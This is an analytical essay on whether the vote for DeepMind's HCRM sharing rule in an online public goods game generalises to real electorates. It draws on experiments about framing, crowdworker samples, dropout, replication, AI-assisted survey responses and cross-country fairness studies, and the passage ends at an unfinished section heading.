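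The players' answers to questions after the vote support the same conclusion. Players said which referee would be better for everyone, for the majority and for themselves, and which would be fairer, more lenient, more predictable and better at encouraging collaboration. Every answer except the one about leniency predicted the vote. The answer about the player's own earnings was by far the best predictor, with a t-statistic of about 26. (A t-statistic is the size of an estimate relative to its uncertainty, and values above 2 usually count as significant.) Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

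Players gave these answers after voting, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice. Dal Bó and colleagues raise this problem about the beliefs they collected after the vote in their own study. It would affect the answer about fairness at least as much as the one about earnings, because fairness is the more respectable reason to give.

A vote that mostly follows the voter's own payout is weak evidence that players recognised a fair rule. The votes still have some value as political evidence, because citizens also consider their own incomes when they vote.

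### Random endowments

The computer randomly assigned each player to be the head player or a tail player. People tend to accept more inequality when they believe the better-off earned their advantage, and in many countries voters disagree about how far incomes are earned. That disagreement could not arise in the game, because every player could see that the head player was simply lucky.

This matters for rules that count contributions as fractions of the endowment. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a head player who pays in 5 of 10 coins receives the same payout as a tail player who pays in 2 of 4. If the endowments were assigned by luck, the equal payout looks like a fair correction. But a head player who had earned the 10 coins by doing best at some task could object that the rule gives no credit for the work behind the extra 3 coins paid in. The libertarian rule would then look better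 than it did in the experiment.

By a rough check of the votes, HCRM did not need unearned inequality to beat the libertarian rule. The counts in the preprint show that it won 79 of 132 votes (60%) in groups where all players had 10 coins, and 371 of 608 (61%) in groups with unequal endowments. They don't show how players would vote if the larger endowments were earned, which could lower HCRM's share in the unequal groups without changing its share in the equal ones. To find out, the researchers would have to let players compete for the larger endowment and then repeat the vote.

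### Equal sharing as the starting point

The players shared the fund equally for ten rounds before any referee appeared. Later the screen showed every payout twice, first as "original project earnings" under equal sharing and then after the referee's action. A free rider under HCRM could see, for example, that equal sharing would have paid 6 coins and that the referee had taken most of them away. A generous contributor saw a bonus added to an equal share.

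Koster and colleagues say that they treated equal sharing as the default partly to show players that a social dilemma could arise. Outside the laboratory, people usually see their pay or profits first and then what the state takes from them, which is closer to the libertarian rule. This difference in starting point can change whether people see the same tax as a gain or a loss.

The researchers checked for this by adding a block of libertarian play after the first ten rounds. They report that players behaved almost identically in the conditions they checked and still preferred HCRM in every case, but they do not publish the data. The check is also limited because these players still played the equal-sharing block first.

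Dal Bó and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point more cleanly, though with a different pair of rules. One version of their game had a tax that made cooperation pay, and the other had no tax. Most students started with the untaxed game, and the instructions described the alternative as a tax. Another 120 students started with the taxed game, and the instructions described the change as a subsidy. In this second group, 50% voted for the untaxed game, compared with 53% of those who had started with it and voted by the same procedure. Changing both the starting point and the wording therefore moved the vote by only three percentage points, whereas a strong preference for the familiar game would have led most of the second group to keep the tax. This makes it less likely that the default decided the votes on HCRM, especially since HCRM beat equal sharing by a wide margin.

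### Learning a rule by playing under it

Nobody told the players how either referee divided the fund. They had ten rounds to work it out from the payouts on the screen. Koster and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose differently when they read about their options than when they learn about them from experience, especially when risk is involved. They also say that the results of a test with described rules might depend on the researcher's wording.

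One result suggests that many players never fully worked out the rules. When asked which referee was more transparent or predictable, players favoured HCRM over strict egalitarian sharing. Yet the egalitarian rule is the simplest possible, and they had already played ten rounds of it before either referee appeared. Koster and colleagues call this answer incongruous. Perhaps players who had earned more under HCRM rated it higher on everything, or took "predictable" to mean that contributing reliably earned them a return. In either case, players who voted for HCRM were judging it by ten rounds of results, and may have had little idea of the principle that produced them.

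In ordinary politics, by contrast, citizens usually hear a proposal described before they live under it. People who read how little HCRM pays to low contributors might find the rule harsh, or they might like it better because they know what it punishes.

However, people can judge a game better after playing it than from a description alone. In one version of the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, 120 students voted before each of five rounds. In the first vote, 51% chose the game in which people earned less, even though they could see the full payoffs of both games. By the fifth vote, after most of them had tried the better game, that share had fallen to 28%.

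That left 34 students who voted for the worse game. Of these, 25 had played the better one, and 18 of the 25 had seen cooperation there exceed cooperation in the worse game by more than 50 percentage points, enough to make the better game more profitable. So about one student in seven had seen good evidence against the worse game and voted for it anyway. These students knew the payoffs, unlike the players under HCRM. Ten rounds with one group of strangers is also a small sample. A player who met an unusually stingy head player under HCRM and a generous one under its rival could easily blame the rule.

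### Voters who overlook how others will adjust

Dal Bó and colleagues designed their experiment to find out why voters might reject a policy that would make them better off. They suspected that people notice what a policy does to them directly but underestimate how much it will change other people's behaviour. The experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The alternative was the same game with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting.

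| Own choice | Other player's choice | Points without the tax | Points with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 11 | 7 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, though it looks like a bad deal because it makes every outcome worse. If both players follow their own interest, they defect without the tax and earn 5 points each, and cooperate with it and earn 8 each. To break down that 3-point gain, the tax takes 4 points from each player if nobody changes their behaviour, a player gains 1 point by switching to cooperation, and the other player's switch adds 6.

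A voter who overlooks that last part will reject the tax. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *q* without the tax and *r* with it. A player who always makes the more profitable choice expects 5 + 6*q* points without the tax and 2 + 6*r* points with it. The tax is worth having if it raises the probability of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points (*r* − *q* > 1/2).

When the computer randomly assigned games to students who had started without the tax, 16% of choices were cooperative in the untaxed game and 92% in the taxed one. Yet of the 528 students at Berkeley and Brown who voted, 53.6% chose the game without the tax. Those who had started in the untaxed game and reported their beliefs expected the tax to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points on average, less than half the actual increase of 76. The students who expected the smallest change were the most likely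 to vote against the tax.

To test whether these beliefs caused the votes, the researchers ran another experiment with 192 students. Each played against a computer that copied the choices of earlier participants, and the students' own moves were fixed in advance. Half saw results from earlier groups in which 50% had cooperated in both games. The other half saw groups in which 17% had cooperated without the tax and 83% with it. About 76% of the first half voted for the untaxed game, compared with 42% of the second. Since the votes didn't affect anyone else's earnings, generosity or envy towards a partner cannot explain them.

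Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that about a third of the students also failed to foresee their own behaviour, voting as if they would keep making the same choice after the rules changed. That estimate depends on a statistical model with fairly strong assumptions, and it is much less certain than the result on students' beliefs about others.

*A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) found the same mistake in a larger experiment, which had 1,104 participants and avoided words such as "tax" and "punishment". When the alternative was a corrective tax, 72.5% of voters preferred to keep the worse rule. The experiment also tested a reform that rewards a player who cooperates alone and fines one who defects alone. Only 30% voted against this reform, in which someone who expects others to keep defecting can still see a personal benefit. Once everyone cooperates,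 nobody collects the reward or pays the fine. So two reforms that both make cooperation the best choice can receive very different support, depending on how they look to someone who expects nobody else to change.

Dal Bó, who reviewed experiments on democratic institutions, also reports that votes for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand their situation. Limited understanding was probably less of a problem in the HCRM experiments, because players had played under both rules before they voted and had seen how the others responded to HCRM, so they didn't have to predict it.

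But voters would lack this protection if a government put HCRM, or something like it, to a referendum. The rule's direct cost is easy to see, since people who contribute little lose their payout. Its main benefit depends on others contributing more in response, and voters in these experiments underrated that kind of effect. An electorate could reject a rule that it would have supported after trying it. The votes in the game are therefore better evidence of whether people would keep such a rule than of whether they would adopt it.

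### When people choose the rule themselves

A rule may also work differently because people voted for it. Researchers have found less tax evasion in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation, and fewer broken irrigation rules where farmers wrote the rules themselves. But communities that choose a rule may have been more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 276 students at Brown University.

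The students played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds in groups of four, with a new partner drawn from the group each round. They then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while their partner cooperated. The fine cut the defector's reward from 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 points for mutual cooperation. After the vote, the computer randomly either counted a group's votes or ignored them and made the decision itself. The students learned which had happened, but not how the others had voted. The researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group's vote or the computer had imposed it.

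| Student's own vote | Cooperated when the group voted in the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

In the first round after the vote, cooperation among supporters of the fine was 24 points higher when their group had chosen it than when the computer had. Opponents behaved the same in both cases. After correcting for the different mix of supporters and opponents, the researchers estimated that the fine raised cooperation in that round about 40% more when voters chose it than when the computer did.

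Even with the fine, cooperating earned a player more only if the partner was at least 94% likely to cooperate too, so a vote could have worked simply by revealing that most of the group wanted to cooperate. The researchers examined this possibility and concluded that it does not explain the effect. Among supporters, the difference lasted through all ten remaining rounds, ranging from 20 to 32 points, although it was not statistically significant in every round. Opponents also cooperated more for a few rounds in the middle when the group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but this faded by the end.

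The effect does not seem to be universal. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirmed it in the 2010 data with a different statistical method, but found no such effect in an experiment where people did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Being able to choose a rule may matter mainly where each person's best action depends on what the others do, as it often does with common funds.

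Koster and colleagues measured contributions in the 20 rounds before the vote, when the experimenters had imposed both rules. They left out the last four rounds, after the vote, so their figures may understate how well HCRM works in a group that has chosen it. But if a government adopted HCRM because online players had voted for it, its citizens would not have made the choice themselves. Like the students whose ballots the computer ignored, they would lack the extra cooperation that comes from a group's own decision.

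### Links between experimental choices and politics

The best evidence that choices in small money games are related to politics comes from studies that compare people's choices in an experiment with their own political views. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv asked a large and varied sample of Americans to divide real money between themselves and another person, and varied how much it cost to give, to see whether each participant cared more about equal shares or a larger total. Those who favoured equality were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and to belong to the Democratic Party.

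Epper, Fehr and Senn studied people in Switzerland, where citizens have voted in national referendums on strongly redistributive policies. They used participants' choices about money to sort them into inequality-averse, altruistic and mainly selfish types. The types differed in their support for redistribution, and concern for others mattered particularly among richer people. Müller and Renes had people in Germany divide money between others, with nothing at stake for themselves. Participants on the political left more often chose equal shares, while those on the right more often chose the larger total.

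These results are evidence against the view that people treat money experiments as a puzzle unrelated to their values. But the experiments were designed to separate participants' views of a good distribution from their own gain, and in the German study participants gained nothing either way. The players who voted on HCRM, by contrast, were choosing a rule for themselves, and their own payout was the best predictor of their choice. The link between politics and choices about fair division may therefore not extend to their votes.

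The evidence on votes over rules is more mixed. In the experiment on fines, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman found no relation between students' political philosophy and their votes. In the experiment on the tax, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster placed 408 students on a scale from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. Among students with similar beliefs about how others would behave, each step towards the conservative end raised the chance of voting against the tax by 3.6 percentage points. When the researchers did not account for those beliefs, they found no robust relation between voting and personal characteristics. The students came from two elite American universities, so a wider range of people might show a clearer pattern.

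Even a strong link between people's choices in an experiment and their political views would not be enough to make the case for HCRM. Suppose that people who choose equality in an experiment are 20 points more likely to support a redistributive tax. That could be true in a country where 30% of voters support the tax and in one where 70% do. The link helps to predict which people will support the tax, but not whether a majority will. The case for HCRM rests on a majority, and to predict one, researchers would have to know how the players who voted differ from the public.

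## Who the players are

Koster and colleagues recruited the players who voted on HCRM from two crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do short online tasks for pay. They advertised there to people in the UK and the USA for about eight months, and paid up to £8 a session. They recorded no personal information, so nobody knows the ages, incomes or political views of the people who preferred HCRM.

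Nobody can recover this information now, because the researchers kept no identifiers and cannot go back and ask the players. Without knowing who belongs to which group, an analyst cannot compare the players with the public or give more weight to underrepresented groups. The researchers used exclusion lists to stop people from playing twice, but they acknowledge that they could not be sure every player was a different person.

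Comparisons between the rules within this sample are still sound, because the computer chose the head player at random and the researchers varied the order of the rules. It is unclear whether other people would have voted the same way. The best evidence comes from studies that asked crowdworkers about themselves or ran the same games with several kinds of people.

### How crowdworkers differ from the public

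In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same tasks to students, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and a representative sample of Americans. The figures below come from the paper's online appendix.

| | Representative US sample | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 31% | 7% |
| Retired | 18% | 2% |
| Single | 32% | 50% |
| Income below $20,000 | 17% | 32% |
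| Income above $70,000 | 31% | 16% |
| No education beyond high school | 20% | 10% |
| White | 71% | 74% |

The crowdworkers were younger and poorer than the public, and hardly any were retired. These differences are a problem for a vote on redistribution, because people with low incomes have the most to gain from it. The comparison dates from 2015 and covers only one platform, so it is at best a rough guide to DeepMind's players.

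The table has no measure of political views, which could matter more. In the tax experiment by Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, each step on the political scale shifted votes by 3.6 percentage points among students with similar beliefs. If votes for HCRM over the libertarian rule followed politics equally closely, and crowdworkers were one step more liberal than the public, correcting for this would lower HCRM's share from 60.8% to about 57%, still a clear majority. The direction of the bias is hard to guess for votes between HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule, because both rules redistribute and HCRM is harsher towards low contributors.

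Crowdworkers also choose their tasks from short descriptions, and a group game may attract some kinds of people more than others. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, ran a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 on Mechanical Turk. They left the topic out of the advertisement to limit this self-selection, but had to warn workers that the task involved live interaction with other people.

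Many more people were lost after the advertisement. Of those who reached the comprehension questions, 83% answered them correctly. Of these, 89% found a group, and 53% of the groups finished with all four members. Multiplying these rates gives the share of people who reached the questions and ended up in the main results, which is only about 39%.

Self-selection may not change behaviour much. Snowberg and Yariv surveyed 819 students at the California Institute of Technology and asked them to divide 100 tokens between themselves and another person. Students who took more than a week to answer the invitation gave away 15 tokens on average, compared with 14 for the whole group. Snowberg and Yariv also cite a study of 16,666 students in Zurich, which found no link between joining laboratory experiments and giving to charity. But these studies compare students with other students, so they cannot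 show how a retired person who has never used a task platform would play or vote.

### Experience and attention

Arechar and colleagues point out that many workers on Mechanical Turk have taken part in hundreds of academic studies. Someone who has played a public goods game before may already know that free riding earns more money. Experienced workers may also doubt that the other players are real if researchers have deceived them before.

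There is little direct evidence on how much earlier visits to a laboratory affect the way people play. Among the Caltech students who had been to the laboratory, those with an above-median number of visits gave away 9.4 tokens out of 100, and those with fewer visits gave away 14. The difference was significant only at the 10% level. In a prisoner's dilemma the two groups behaved almost alike, with 69% and 66% defecting.

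Inattention is easier to measure. In 2019, Snowberg and Yariv added three attention checks to their survey of Mechanical Turk workers, and 212 of 1,264 respondents failed at least one. Excluding those respondents noticeably changed only one average, the score on a short reasoning test. These workers earned half as much as the earlier sample, and again the answers hardly changed. Similarly, in *Economic Games on the Internet* (2012), Amir, Rand and Gal had 756 workers play four economic games and found results comparable to those from laboratories, even though nobody could earn more than $1 from a game.

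Careless voting would probably have made HCRM look less popular than it was. Suppose that a fifth of the players chose at random, so that half of them voted for HCRM. If *p* is HCRM's share among the attentive players, its total share against the liberal egalitarian rule is

0.8*p* + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.545,

which gives *p* = 0.556. The careless players would have hidden about one point of its lead. Players who always picked the first option would have had a similar effect, because HCRM came first in some groups and second in others.

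### Players who leave

People rarely walk out of a laboratory experiment, but an online player can close the browser or lose the connection, leaving the other three waiting. In the experiment by Arechar and colleagues, 84 players, or 18% of those who began the game, dropped out. If they had left independently, about 45% of groups would have stayed complete (0.82⁴ = 0.45). In fact 53% did, so the departures were somewhat concentrated in the same groups. Players were much more likely to leave just after another member of their group had left, possibly because the delay made them lose interest.

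When someone drops out of a group game, researchers have to decide what to do with the remaining players. Arechar and colleagues let them continue in a smaller group. DeepMind's researchers replaced anyone who ran out of time twice with a bot that played at random, and excluded games with missing data from the analysis. Arechar and colleagues warn that using bots this way can affect even the groups that nobody leaves, because players no longer know whether the others are real.

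Dropout would distort the vote if the rule caused players to quit. For example, a head player who received almost nothing under HCRM might leave in annoyance. Excluding that game would also remove a likely vote against HCRM, making the rule look more popular than it was.

Arechar and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern and did not find it. Players who left had not earned less than those who stayed, nor had they contributed a different amount, and letting players fine one another did not change the dropout rate. Most departures came in the first round of each part of the session, after players had waited for the others to finish reading. This is reassuring, but all their players had equal endowments and shared the fund equally, so no rule gave one player lower payouts than the rest.

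We can work out how strong the bias would have to be to change the results. Nearly half of the groups in the experiment by Arechar and colleagues lost at least one player. If DeepMind's researchers similarly excluded as many games from the final tests as they kept, HCRM would lose its overall lead over the liberal egalitarian rule only if 54.5% of the missing players preferred that rule, which is conceivable. Overturning its win over strict egalitarian sharing would require 66.2% of them to prefer equal shares, which is hard to believe.

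### Levels and effects

Arechar and colleagues also ran their game with 72 participants in laboratories at Harvard and Yale, using the same instructions and screens. Each player received 20 points a round. The table shows average contributions from the 62 complete online groups and the 18 laboratory groups.

| | Laboratory | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Tenth round | 4.6 | 7.9 |
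| Average over ten rounds | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Average over ten later rounds with fines | 16.3 | 17.2 |

The crowdworkers contributed about 50% more than the laboratory players, so their experience with such games had evidently not made them stingier. They were also older, but age explained only part of the difference. Contributions fell at a similar rate in both groups, and players in both responded about equally strongly to what the others had contributed in the previous round.

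Fines raised contributions by 8.0 points in the laboratory and 4.6 online. A researcher using only crowdworkers would therefore have found the right direction of the effect for students but underestimated its size. One reason is that the crowdworkers already contributed more than half of their points, so they had less room to improve.

Snowberg and Yariv found a similar pattern across a much wider set of tasks. Average behaviour differed between students, crowdworkers and the representative sample, but the relationships between behaviours were similar. Crowdworkers and the representative sample also gave noisier answers than students, so researchers need more crowdworkers than students to measure something equally well. They can often afford the larger sample because crowdworkers cost less. In Arechar and colleagues' study, a complete group of four cost about $47 online and $80 in the laboratory.

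These comparisons support the claim that contributions respond to the sharing rule better than the claim that most people prefer HCRM. Effects like the first often have the same direction in different groups of people. The share of a population that would vote for HCRM is the kind of result that differs most between samples. When the lead is only a few points, a modest difference between crowdworkers and the public could reverse it.

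How much players contribute could also influence the votes, because HCRM penalizes contributions below about half of the endowment. In the first round, the laboratory players contributed 55% of their points and the crowdworkers 75%. People who start close to the threshold would incur the penalty more often, at least until they learned how the rule works, and they might like HCRM less as a result.

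### Weighting the votes

To see how much weighting could change a vote, take the ages in Snowberg and Yariv's samples, and suppose that HCRM won 56% of the votes of players under 55 and 46% of the votes of older ones. (These vote shares are invented, because DeepMind did not record ages.)

| Age | Share of players | Share of public | Weight of each vote | Votes for HCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 93% | 69% | 69/93 = 0.74 | 56% |
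| 55 or over | 7% | 31% | 31/7 = 4.43 | 46% |

Without weights, HCRM receives 0.93 × 56 + 0.07 × 46 = 55.3% of the vote. With weights, it receives 0.69 × 56 + 0.31 × 46 = 52.9%. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because each older player now counts about six times as much as a younger one, so a few unusual older players can move the result. In this example, 1,000 weighted votes are about as precise as 530 votes from a sample that already matched the public.

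Suppose instead that votes depend on an unmeasured trait, strong dislike of free riders, and that HCRM wins 65% of the votes of people who have it and 40% of everyone else's. If people with the trait make up 60% of the players but 40% of the public, HCRM gets 55% in the experiment and would get 50% in the country. If the trait is equally common at all ages, weighting by age leaves the result at 55%. The weighted sample would match the public by age, and the analyst would have no sign that anything was wrong.

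In Snowberg and Yariv's study, Caltech students put an average of 143 out of 200 tokens into a risky investment, while Mechanical Turk workers put in 98. Weighting the students to be representative by gender changed their average to 138, and weighting them by race changed it to 155. Gender and race therefore did not account for most of the gap between the two groups.

DeepMind's data do not allow even the simple correction by age. Even if its players had the same age profile as other crowdworkers, we would not know how the older ones voted. A short questionnaire would have helped. Arechar and colleagues asked for demographic details at the end of each session, so they could tell that age explained only part of the gap between their two samples.

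### How often results recur

A result should at least appear again when other researchers repeat the experiment with the same kind of people. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals, with samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect. The repeats produced a significant effect in the same direction in 11 of the 18 (61%), and the new effects were on average 66% as large as the original ones. Colin Camerer, an economist on the project, counted four clear failures and three near misses among the other seven, according to Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016).

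Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested whether experiments on Mechanical Turk replicate. They had 162 researchers bet on which of 41 studies, published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018, would replicate. They then repeated the 12 studies with the best odds, the 12 with the worst, and two chosen at random.

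| | Repeated | Successful | Average effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory economics | 18 | 11 (61%) | 66% |
| Mechanical Turk | 26 | 14 (54%) | 45% |

The gap in effect sizes may be smaller than it looks, because Holzmeister and colleagues give 59% for the laboratory project in their own comparison. With only 26 studies, the true success rate for online experiments could be anywhere from about 33% to 73%, so there is no good evidence that they are less reliable than laboratory ones. However, Holzmeister and colleagues checked internet addresses and turned away 29% of the workers who accepted their tasks, and they warn against applying their results to experiments without similar checks.

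The 45% average combines 14 successful repetitions, in which the effect was about 70% of its original size, with 12 failures, in which it was about 3%. Even a real effect is therefore likely to be smaller than first reported. If HCRM's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule shrank to 70% of its original size, HCRM's share would fall from 54.5% to about 53%.

The HCRM study has some advantages over the typical study in these projects. The original experiments on Mechanical Turk had 292 participants on average, while each of HCRM's comparisons with the three philosophical rules had at least 740. Koster and colleagues also fixed their sample sizes in advance, did not stop early when the results looked good, and published their data. The closest thing to a replication is the test of HCMD-zero, a similar rule that did about as well against the same rival. That test came from the same research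 group, so a replication by outsiders would still be useful.

Repeating the experiment with the same design would still leave some doubt. Holzmeister and colleagues point out that if more people drop out of one condition than another, an experiment can give the same misleading result every time.

### Answers from AI systems

Crowdworkers can now ask a chatbot for help with a task, or leave the whole task to an AI agent. According to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), agents working without human involvement make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Help from chatbots is the more likely problem, but published estimates of it range from 0% to 35%. Most of these estimates come from single studies, and some of those studies chose tasks because they invite AI use.

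To get a better estimate, the researchers surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform many academics use. They also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the work they had submitted. AI-assisted submissions were rare and concentrated among a small number of workers, but researchers routinely approved them. This weakens the worker's approval record, one of the platforms' standard safeguards. Arechar and colleagues, for example, admitted only workers who had had at least 90% of their earlier tasks approved. A worker who relies on a chatbot can meet that requirement if nobody rejects the work.

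The rate of AI use seems to depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 respondents in total. AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily produce better data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding instructions and questions aimed at AI systems. None of their respondents used an agent that controls the browser.

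Most of this evidence concerns written answers. A chatbot is not much help in a coin game where players only have to choose a number from 0 to 10 within two minutes. But if an agent did play, researchers would find it harder to notice. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) includes answers from 44 researchers who had seen crowdworkers use AI. The sign they mentioned most often was writing style, and a coin game gives researchers no writing to judge. Alsobay and colleagues removed idle players from their games, which catches people who have walked away but not an agent that keeps clicking. Holzmeister and colleagues warn that their address checks may miss answers from language models.

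This problem almost certainly did not affect the votes on HCRM, because Koster and colleagues released their preprint in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Simpler bots already existed, but Snowberg and Yariv saw no sign in 2019 that any had completed their survey.

Anyone who repeats the experiment today will have to check for AI players, especially in Democratic AI, where the virtual players learn by imitating the recorded games. If AI agents had played some of those games, the system would be designing a rule partly for other AI systems. If agents also took part in the final test, they would be voting on that rule.

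## How cooperation and fairness differ between societies

DeepMind recruited its players in the UK and the USA. A rule that they voted for could fail in another society if people there responded to it differently, for instance by contributing so little that few reached HCRM's threshold. It could also fail if they contributed as British and American players do but thought the rule unfair. Researchers have used bargaining and public goods games to study behaviour, and have studied judgements of fairness by asking people to divide money between strangers.

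### Games in small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers almost nothing.

In the late 1990s, Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran this and related games in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money in some societies to more than half in others. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) highlight two findings from this work in *Attitudes to inequality*. The first is that people in all 15 societies departed substantially from purely selfish behaviour. The second is that features of the society, particularly how much people traded in markets and how much they gained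 from working together, predicted how they played, while participants' individual characteristics did not.

The second finding limits what statistical weighting can do. If societies play differently because their people make a living in different ways, weighting British players to match another society's ages and incomes would not show how people in that society play.

### Conditional cooperation in four countries

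The ultimatum game involves bargaining, whereas HCRM depends on contributions to a common fund. In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran a public goods game with students in the USA, the UK, Morocco and Turkey. They chose Morocco and Turkey because both are far from the USA and the UK in surveys of values. Students played once in groups of four, with 20 tokens per player and a return of 0.4 tokens for every token contributed.

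The researchers wanted to know why contributions differ, so they measured two possible causes separately. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The student also guessed the actual average, and earned more for a better guess. A student who guesses 8 and has written 5 next to 8 in the table should contribute 5. This prediction was exactly right for more than 61% of students in every country.

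| | USA | UK | Morocco | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 106 | 88 | 80 | 86 |
| Average contribution | 7.10 | 7.88 | 4.63 | 5.65 |
| Average guess about the others | 8.88 | 8.72 | 6.22 | 8.38 |
| Rise in own contribution per extra token from the others | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Conditional cooperators were the largest group in all four samples, and their share did not differ significantly between samples. Weber and colleagues conclude that attitudes to cooperation are similar and that the gap in contributions comes mainly from how much people expect others to contribute. In their simulation, expectations account for 37% of the gap between the two pairs of countries and attitudes account for 14%.

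Those figures leave about half of the gap unexplained, and expectations explain the gap better for Morocco than for Turkey. The Turkish students expected almost as much of others as the American students did, yet contributed 1.45 tokens less. The last row of the table also shows a difference in attitudes that doesn't appear in a count of conditional cooperators. By the paper's estimates, American and Moroccan students with similar backgrounds would contribute about the same if the others contributed 5 tokens each. If the others contributed all 20, the Moroccan student would contribute about 3.3 tokens less. This difference is therefore largest at the high contributions that a successful rule is meant to produce.

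However, all of this happened under equal sharing, where players lose money on every token they contribute, so students who expect little from others have a good reason to hold back. Under the libertarian rule, a player's payout does not depend on the others, so a pessimist has as much reason to contribute as an optimist. HCRM also rewards a player's own contribution, but in a more complicated way. Low expectations should therefore reduce contributions less under HCRM than under equal sharing, though nobody has tested this with Moroccan players.

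Other studies suggest that conditional cooperation is common in very different places. Weber and colleagues cite similar results from Russia, Vietnam, Colombia and Ethiopian groups that manage forests together. Pooling the earlier experiments, they found 59% conditional cooperators in 20 Western samples and 51% in five non-Western samples, a difference that could be due to chance. Free riders were more common in the Western samples (21%) than in the others (12%). Five non-Western samples are few, but they don't support the idea that cooperation is particularly Western.

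### Students and their countries

The four-country study recruited students from only one university in each country, so a difference between two universities can look like a difference between two nations. The Moroccan students attended an agricultural college, and 89% of them described their family's income as average or better, compared with 42% of the students at the university in Istanbul. Weber and colleagues chose students to keep the samples similar in age and education, and say that measuring whole countries would take about 1,000 people in each.

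Students can differ a great deal from the general population of their own country. Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026), in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, asked American MBA students to divide money between other people. 44% of the students fit none of the three standard views of fairness, a much larger share than in representative American samples. The students also cared much more about the cost of redistribution.

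Even within the four samples, nationality explained little. The researchers tried to predict the entries in the students' tables from the others' contributions, each student's country and several facts about their background. Together, these explained 15% of the variation. The other 85% was among students whom the model could not tell apart, including students from the same university who were answering the same question.

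### Dividing money in 60 countries

The best evidence on fairness comes from the general population rather than from students. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold about 80% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup drew a representative sample of at least 1,000 people in each country in 2018.

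Each participant acted as a spectator and made one decision about two real workers, who had done a job online. One worker had received $6 and the other nothing. The spectator could leave this as it was, move $1.50 to the second worker or give each of them $3. (The researchers adjusted the sums to local prices.) The spectators were randomly divided into three groups:

- In the luck group, a lottery had decided who got the $6.
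- In the merit group, the more productive worker had got it.
- In the efficiency group, a lottery had decided, and half of any money taken from the first worker was lost on the way to the second.

The researchers measured the inequality each spectator left between the two workers as the difference in their earnings divided by the sum. This measure is 1 when one worker gets everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split.

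In an early presentation also called *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported that, across all countries, spectators accepted 0.259 more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck. This is equivalent to about 26% of people switching from an equal split to leaving one worker with everything. Losing half of the transferred money raised accepted inequality by only 0.050. Most people therefore cared much more about why one worker had more than about what it cost to change it. Similarly, the group's total contributions did not help predict how DeepMind's players voted. A government might therefore not persuade many people in any country by arguing that HCRM makes the group richer.

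The largest disagreements were about luck. When a lottery had decided the outcome, Norwegians left the least inequality and people in China left the most, followed by people in Vietnam and India. According to *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the published study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance.

The UK and the USA are among the 14 countries where the amount of inequality people left depended most on whether the money came from luck or performance. India and China are at the other end of the ranking. DeepMind therefore tested a rule that corrects for lucky endowments on people who distinguish unusually sharply between luck and performance. The British left less inequality than people in most countries when a lottery had decided who got the money, and were near the middle when performance had. Americans were near the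 middle after a lottery, but when performance had decided, they left more inequality than people in all but three of the 60 countries.

Turkey, the UK and Morocco ranked 13th, 14th and 15th when countries were ordered from least to most accepting of inequality due to luck, but in the four-country study's public goods game, British students contributed far more than Turkish and Moroccan students. Although the two experiments used different kinds of people, their results suggest that a society can resemble Britain in its judgements of luck without resembling it in cooperation, so a designer would have to check both.

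### Three views of fairness and three sharing rules

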